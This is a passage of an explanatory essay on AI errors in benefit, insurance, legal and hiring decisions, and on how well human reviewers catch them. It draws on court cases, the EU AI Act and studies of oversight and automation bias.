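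UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. It said those decisions follow the government's criteria for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The judge did not rule on whether nH Predict had caused any wrongful refusals.

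According to the complaint, more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 1,000 refusals, that would mean two appeals. The error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2%, if the other 998 refusals were correct, to nearly 100%, if they were all wrong. To estimate it, doctors would have to review a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

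If staff treated the estimates as limits, they would also repeat Robodebt's mistake of applying an average to an individual. Among patients who need 16 days of care on average, some may need 10 days and others 30. An insurer could then send home a patient who can't yet walk, even if the estimate was accurate for the group.

### Invented cases in court filings

A language model can make a different kind of error by citing court decisions that do not exist. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm US$5,000.

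Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions involving AI-invented material. It listed 509 cases in early November 2025 and more than 1,200 by April 2026. Like the incident databases, it doesn't include the total number of uses, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate or determine whether AI now cites cases less accurately than before.

Judges have made the same mistake. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told Senator Charles Grassley that a staff member had used ChatGPT in one case and Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both drafts had gone out without the usual checks. In a Georgia divorce case the same year, *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on non-existent cases.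 An appeals court caught the error and cancelled the order.

These errors can do serious harm, since a false precedent might cause someone to lose a home or custody of a child. But checking whether a case exists requires no judgment about fairness. A clerk with access to a legal database can do it in minutes, just as a chemist can look up a reference in a scientific paper. Courts also have an advantage over most workplaces in catching mistakes, because the other side has a strong reason to look for them. That protection is much weaker when the opponent has no lawyer.

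Errors in legal reasoning are harder to find than invented citations. A brief may cite a real case but exaggerate what the court decided, or leave out facts the ruling depended on. Counting invented citations therefore captures the errors that are easiest to prove, which may not be the most harmful.

### Rulings by models and by judges

In an experiment reported in *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a fictional war crimes case that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side the precedent favoured. The judges tended to respond to how sympathetic the defendant was and not to the precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, even when Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like a human judge.

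Whether this counts as a success for AI depends on what judges should do. Someone who thinks similar cases should always have similar results will prefer GPT-4o's rulings, while someone who thinks judges should soften harsh rules may prefer the human ones. However, the features that made the defendant sympathetic were supposed to be legally irrelevant. A grader has to choose between these views before calculating an error rate, a problem that coding tests rarely have.

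Some legal questions do have a clear answer. In a later paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a case about which state's law governs a car accident. It reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges had done so only about half the time. That is better than the low success rate of language models on legal assignments in the MIT study might suggest. But the experiment gave the model a tidy file with agreed facts, whereas judges in a real trial may have to decide which of two witnesses is lying.

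### Reasons and a human decision-maker

Some objections to automated decisions would remain even if the decisions were accurate. If Robodebt had used exact pay records and never claimed too much, people might still have objected to having nobody explain their debt or listen to them. They would be asking for both reasons and a human decision-maker, and an agency could provide either without the other.

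Reasons help people find errors. If Amato's letter had stated that officials assumed she earned the same amount in all 26 fortnights, she could have seen the mistake immediately. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies using automated decisions explain in plain language how the process works, give people a clear path to review and let independent experts examine the rules. These recommendations would all still allow software to make the first decision. A human official who writes only "application refused" would not meet the same standard.

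The demand for a human decision-maker doesn't depend on AI making errors. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, the people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle be tried too, and knows what losing one's liberty would mean. An AI system has no such stake, however accurate it is. In the formula for expected loss, the missing stake adds to *k*, the loss from having no person involved, which is presumably larger for a prison sentence than for a parking fine.

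Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces.

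Arbitration is moving towards the same division of work. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The AI drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator must review and sign. This review is a stronger safeguard if the arbitrator reads the evidence and not only the draft.

Defenders of automation reply that human adjudicators are slow and inconsistent, and the evidence supports them. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88%. Differences in the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

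The effort to compensate Dutch parents had similar problems, although people were making the decisions and trying to be generous. Officials rejected 14,805 parents after a quick first check but recognised them as victims after a full assessment. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, by the end of 2025 judges had ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the deadline 14,083 times. Clearing the claims on one route for further damages would have taken at least another ten to twenty years, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance. A family that waits that long for a careful human decision may lose more than one that quickly gets a slightly less accurate decision from a computer.

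Consistency has limited value if the rule is wrong. An inconsistent official might have spared some Robodebt claimants, but the software applied the same false assumption to everyone. A sensible compromise would be to let software approve straightforward claims and require an official to investigate before the agency refuses a claim or accuses someone of fraud. The Dutch and Michigan cases suggest that this would work only if the official had time to investigate, the power to make exceptions and no target for recovering money.

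### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act has a list of high-risk uses, which is in effect a legislature's forecast of where AI will do serious harm. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Essential services include public benefits, credit scores and the pricing of health and life insurance. The justice entry covers AI that helps judges interpret facts and law or apply the law, as well as similar tools for arbitration.

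Most of the listed uses are normative because they help decide what someone may have or do, or whom to suspect. One use, influencing how people vote, is clearly persuasive. Critical infrastructure is technical, and a separate part of the Act covers AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Legislators therefore seem to have expected harm mainly where an institution has power over a person or where a failure could physically injure someone.

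The Act's list mostly leaves out ordinary conversation. It does not include chatbots that give relationship advice, though the Act separately bans some kinds of harmful manipulation and generally requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It also leaves out coding agents that can delete a company's database, unless they are part of a listed system. The list includes safety systems for water supplies but not companion chatbots, so lawmakers probably did not see social content as the main source of danger.

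The list reflects a political judgment, and a use's inclusion is not evidence that AI does harm there. The rules will not produce such evidence soon either. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The forecast may also miss systems like Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A European agency that sent false debts to 400,000 people after dividing their annual pay by 26 might not be using AI under the Act. A model that learns from past applications, like the Dutch one, would fall within the definition, and its use in deciding benefits would probably be high-risk.

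## Whether people catch AI errors in social tasks

Most safeguards for courts and benefit offices depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong. People often miss these errors, in logic puzzles as well as in moral dilemmas and bail decisions. Whether they catch a mistake seems to depend more on how soon and how clearly it shows up than on whether the task is social.

### What a reviewer needs

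To catch an error in time, a reviewer needs a standard of correctness, access to the facts, enough time, independence and the power to overrule the AI. An independent reviewer reaches a view without relying on the AI's answer and does not gain from a particular result. The table applies these conditions to three errors.

| Condition | A failed software test | An unsound benefit refusal | Harmful advice in a private conversation |
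|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The expected output, fixed in advance | The law, which may use vague terms such as "good cause" | Often none that everyone accepts |
| Facts | The code and the test result | A file that may lack the claimant's side | The user's account only |
| Time | Seconds, and anyone can repeat the test | Minutes, or months on appeal | The user may act before anyone else knows |
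| Independence | The result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the code | The official may see the software's answer first | The user may want the advice to be right |
| Power | A developer can block the release | An official or tribunal can reverse the decision | The user can ignore the advice but sees no reason to |

Software appears to do well in this comparison because a failed test revealed the error. When no test covers a flaw, a code reviewer is not much better off than the official with an incomplete file.

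Formal authority to override an AI system is also not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers must know they may override the system, must have trained on cases where it was wrong, and must be able to slow things down without damaging their careers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If an agency sends staff only the low-confidence outputs, they will never see the high-confidence mistakes.

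### Why a reviewer can make results worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people and AI working together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

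A perfect reviewer would accept the AI's right answers and correct the wrong ones, so the pair could never do worse than the AI. Real reviewers also reject right answers. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors but wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct answers, the pair's accuracy is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)d$$

If a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's errors and overturns 5% of its correct answers (invented figures), review raises accuracy from 60% to 73% with a weaker AI but lowers it from 90% to 89.5% with a stronger one. In the formula for expected loss, the overturned correct answers would add to the cost of checking, *v*.

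The type of task mattered too. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the result, pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when making decisions, but gained when creating content. Someone writing with AI can keep a good paragraph and rewrite a bad one, while someone making a decision mostly has to accept or reject the AI's answer. Oversight usually involves the same choice.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and the ones from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. In *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse the studies, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested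 the AI by itself. Results were better when the person and the AI did separate parts of a task than under other arrangements, though the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test. They checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

Neither analysis sorts tasks by social content. Identifying a tumour and granting parole are both decisions, so the poor results for decisions can't show that social errors are harder to catch.

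### Wrong advice about facts and about morals

People follow wrong AI advice even when they could find the error with a minute's thought. Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the tempting answer on some of the puzzles, chosen at random. When participants asked about one of these puzzles, they followed the wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The group with AI solved 31.5% of these puzzles, compared with 45.8% for the group without it. The puzzles had clear right answers, and participants had all the facts and were free to reject the advice, so people can fail to catch AI errors even when a task isn't social.

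Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect in five experiments. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the experiments used questions that AI models usually get wrong, about visual details in films such as the colour of a team's uniform. AI advice reduced "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, but raised confidence from 30% to 76%. This is bad for oversight because a reviewer who admits being unsure can pass the case to someone else.

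Wrong moral advice is harder to define. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell your uncle a laptop when a stranger would pay $100 more. In one experiment, 490 people gave an opinion, tried out an AI adviser on other problems, and then read its advice on the dilemma. For some of them, the adviser's answers to the other problems were ridiculous, such as telling a person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. On average, people changed their opinion by 18.5 points on a 100-point scale after reading the advice on the dilemma, and whether the earlier advice had been ridiculous made no significant difference to the AI's influence.

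That doesn't prove they missed an error. The advice on the dilemma itself was sensible whichever adviser they had met, so they could reasonably find it persuasive even if the adviser was bad. In a further experiment, obviously absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive, but good reasons made it no more persuasive than giving no reasons at all.

The best factual comparison is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). People discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an AI that had a good or bad record in earlier conversations. The table shows how often the AI persuaded them.

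| Did people learn the right answers? | AI that had always been right | AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people were no better at using the AI's record on factual questions than Landes and colleagues' participants were on moral ones. Unlike those in the factual experiment, however, people in the moral experiment could see for themselves that the earlier advice was useless. They rated it very poorly but were still influenced, so people may have some extra difficulty with moral advice.

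Uncertainty may partly explain this. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews experiments in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but conformed more to robots when the task was uncertain, such as judging someone's emotions. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI moral recommendations that came with reasons influenced people about as much as pressure from other humans did. However, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks.

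### Bias that no single decision reveals

Some errors are visible only across many cases. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose which job applicants to invite for an interview. Without AI, they chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Even people with a low opinion of the AI's recommendations were sometimes influenced by them.

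Each choice was defensible because the candidates were about equally good, so even a careful reviewer would find nothing to correct in a single file. A reviewer would soon see the bias by counting how often each group was chosen. In 20 choices, each between two equally qualified candidates from different groups, a fair selector would pick the same group 18 or more times in only about one of every 2,500 sets of 20.

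Warning people that an AI is biased may not stop them from following it either. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers told some of them that their AI took account of gender and nationality and could lead them to discriminate. These professionals followed its advice about 55% of the time, as did others who were given a fair AI.

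The professionals earned more if the people they chose performed well, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85% in the hiring task). Someone judging the advice by performance would therefore disagree with someone judging it by fairness about which recommendations were wrong.

### Judges who depart from a risk score

Judges have more expertise and independence than most reviewers, and they have clear authority to overrule software. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied what happened when judges in Virginia received scores predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The scores changed the sentences judges gave, but judges systematically departed from the recommendations, and neither public safety nor incarceration rates detectably improved.

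Judges' departures from the risk scores weren't necessarily mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper found that judges were lenient with young offenders, whom the scores rated as high-risk. Judges may predict crime as well as the scores do and still be lenient because they consider young people less blameworthy.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) separated judges' aims from their skill. They studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city, where an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

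The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge who differed from it only in being more lenient would do equally well. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 15 of them miss court or are arrested. If only 13 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

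By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

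Bail judges also get feedback on only one kind of mistake. They may hear about it when someone they released commits a crime, but they can't find out whether someone they detained would have committed one. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved only by comparing strict and lenient judges, who saw similar defendants because the court assigned cases almost at random. An individual judge can't make that comparison. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence, which suggests that they learned from the wrong cases.

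An algorithm's recommendation can change a judge's bail decision without changing the judge's view of the defendant. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation risk less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that public scrutiny did not improve judges' use of an algorithm's recommendations. Judges facing re-election more often followed recommendations to detain defendants just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

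### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, concludes from evidence like this that many oversight rules do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of such algorithms. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies call for, so the policies make faulty systems look safe. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm, point to the official who signs each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would instead require institutions to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

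The Michigan fraud findings fit this argument, since 44% of the accusations were false even when staff had taken part. Policies that keep a person in the loop have also stayed popular, and Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

The best reply to Green is that some overseers add information. In *Better Together* (2026), which shares its title with the paper on the hiring experiment, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report their randomised trial in child protection. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would end up in foster care. The total sample was 4,681.

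Children in the group whose teams saw the algorithm's score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. The teams with the score did not choose whom to investigate by score alone. The algorithm used a family's history, but the workers also knew what the caller had just reported. Meeting notes suggest that the score freed them to think about what had changed in the family.

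This trial tested the effect of giving workers an algorithm's score. Green asks how human oversight changes an algorithm's decisions, and testing that would require a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone. The law didn't allow this, so Grimon and Mills estimated the result instead. They concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better than the score alone and treated Hispanic and low-income families more fairly.

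*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives a smaller example from recruitment, where human review corrected part of a bias that an AI had introduced. The AI's suggested candidates scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness. Recruiters who reviewed the suggestions raised the score to 0.791, but searching by hand gave 0.813.

Green is right that a person's signature doesn't show that they caught the AI's errors. But his first objection is too general, because whether it holds depends on who the overseers are and what they know. Child protection has about as much social content as any kind of work, and oversight seems to have worked better there than in bail decisions, which judges usually made from a report before the hearing.

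### Disagreement as a measure of how checkable a task is

If qualified people disagree about whether an AI's answer is acceptable, one reviewer's verdict is a poor test of it. Disagreement between raters is therefore a cheap measure of how checkable a task is. Suppose two reviewers each give the right yes-or-no verdict with probability *q*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of cases in which they agree is *A* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If reviewers are right more often than not,

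$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers to people in distress agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they disagreed only because of mistakes, each would have been right about 82% to 87% of the time. Agreement was weak in the check on the Copilot study's method, which suggests that it can be hard to judge even whether a chatbot has finished a task.

People can also disagree because they reasonably value different things. Two officials may read the same file with equal care and differ on whether a sick relative is "good cause" for missing a deadline. Their disagreement is not an error, and more training would not remove it.

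Researchers can partly separate the two by having people judge the same cases again some weeks later. Suppose pairs of officials agree on 70% of cases. If each official repeats their verdict only 72% of the time, the cases are probably hard and the verdicts noisy. If each repeats it 95% of the time, the officials hold stable but different views. Those views may reflect values or a lasting difference in skill, which is why the bail study had to compare judges at the same release rate. Researchers could also give everyone more facts and see which disagreements disappear, since those came from missing information.

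Agreement doesn't prove a verdict is right, either, since a whole department can agree on an unlawful rule. *Beyond accuracy* counts an AI's answer as correct if it matches a label that people assigned, but warns that some labels may be wrong.

When people disagree about an AI's answer because their values differ, the rate at which they catch errors can't be measured until someone chooses a standard for what counts as an error. Courts and legislatures can set that standard for decisions about public benefits. For advice about a marriage, the best available standard may be what the user would endorse on reflection, which no outside reviewer knows.

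### Remedies

Random sampling can show how common errors are, which appeals can't do when hardly anyone appeals, as in the nH Predict case. If doctors reviewed a random 400 refusals and found 10% of them wrong, the true rate would probably be within 3 percentage points of that. Sampling can also reveal a bias like the one in the résumé experiment. But it corrects only the sampled cases unless the agency is willing to reopen the rest.

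Appeals bring in the person who knows the facts and has the most reason to find the mistake. They miss people who don't know anything went wrong, and nobody appeals against an undeserved approval. A successful appeal also does little for other people if the agency ignores the ruling in similar cases, as happened with Robodebt.

A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If each catches 30% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If both miss the same errors, they catch only 30%. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI did better than either alone because their errors differed. But those cases had known diagnoses, so the result may not carry over to disputes about fairness. The second reviewer also shouldn't see the first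 one's answer. *More Isn't Always Better* cites experiments in which people gave an obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials after everyone around them had done so.

The medical study suggests that an AI reviewer could usefully join human ones, but it can't supply facts that the user left out.

Tracking outcomes has the strongest evidence behind it, since people in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned whom to trust only when they got feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, however, people still accepted most of the faulty advice even with instant feedback and a small payment for right answers. Together, these raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Feedback also takes more work to get outside the laboratory. The child protection researchers,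 for example, had to link welfare files to hospital records.

### Delayed, private and disputed outcomes

No study has planted equally serious errors in matched social and technical tasks and counted how many of them people catch. Most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes, so it is weak evidence of how people check AI at work. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that social content alone makes errors hard to catch. People accepted about four in five wrong answers to puzzles with no social content, and the child protection teams seem to have improved on an algorithm in a highly social task.

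Delay and privacy explain missed AI errors better than a task's social content does, and neither is unique to social tasks. A flaw in a program may take years to appear, and a developer may work alone with an AI that nobody else monitors. Organisations can address both problems by following up cases and having someone else review a sample. A counselling service that did this would catch more errors without making its work less interpersonal, though some clients might say less if they knew a stranger could read their conversations.

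Tasks are often normative partly because people dispute what the right outcome is. For example, no follow-up will settle what counts as "good cause". Normative content can therefore directly make errors harder to catch, whereas interpersonal and persuasive content probably does so mainly when the conversation is private or its effects are slow to appear.
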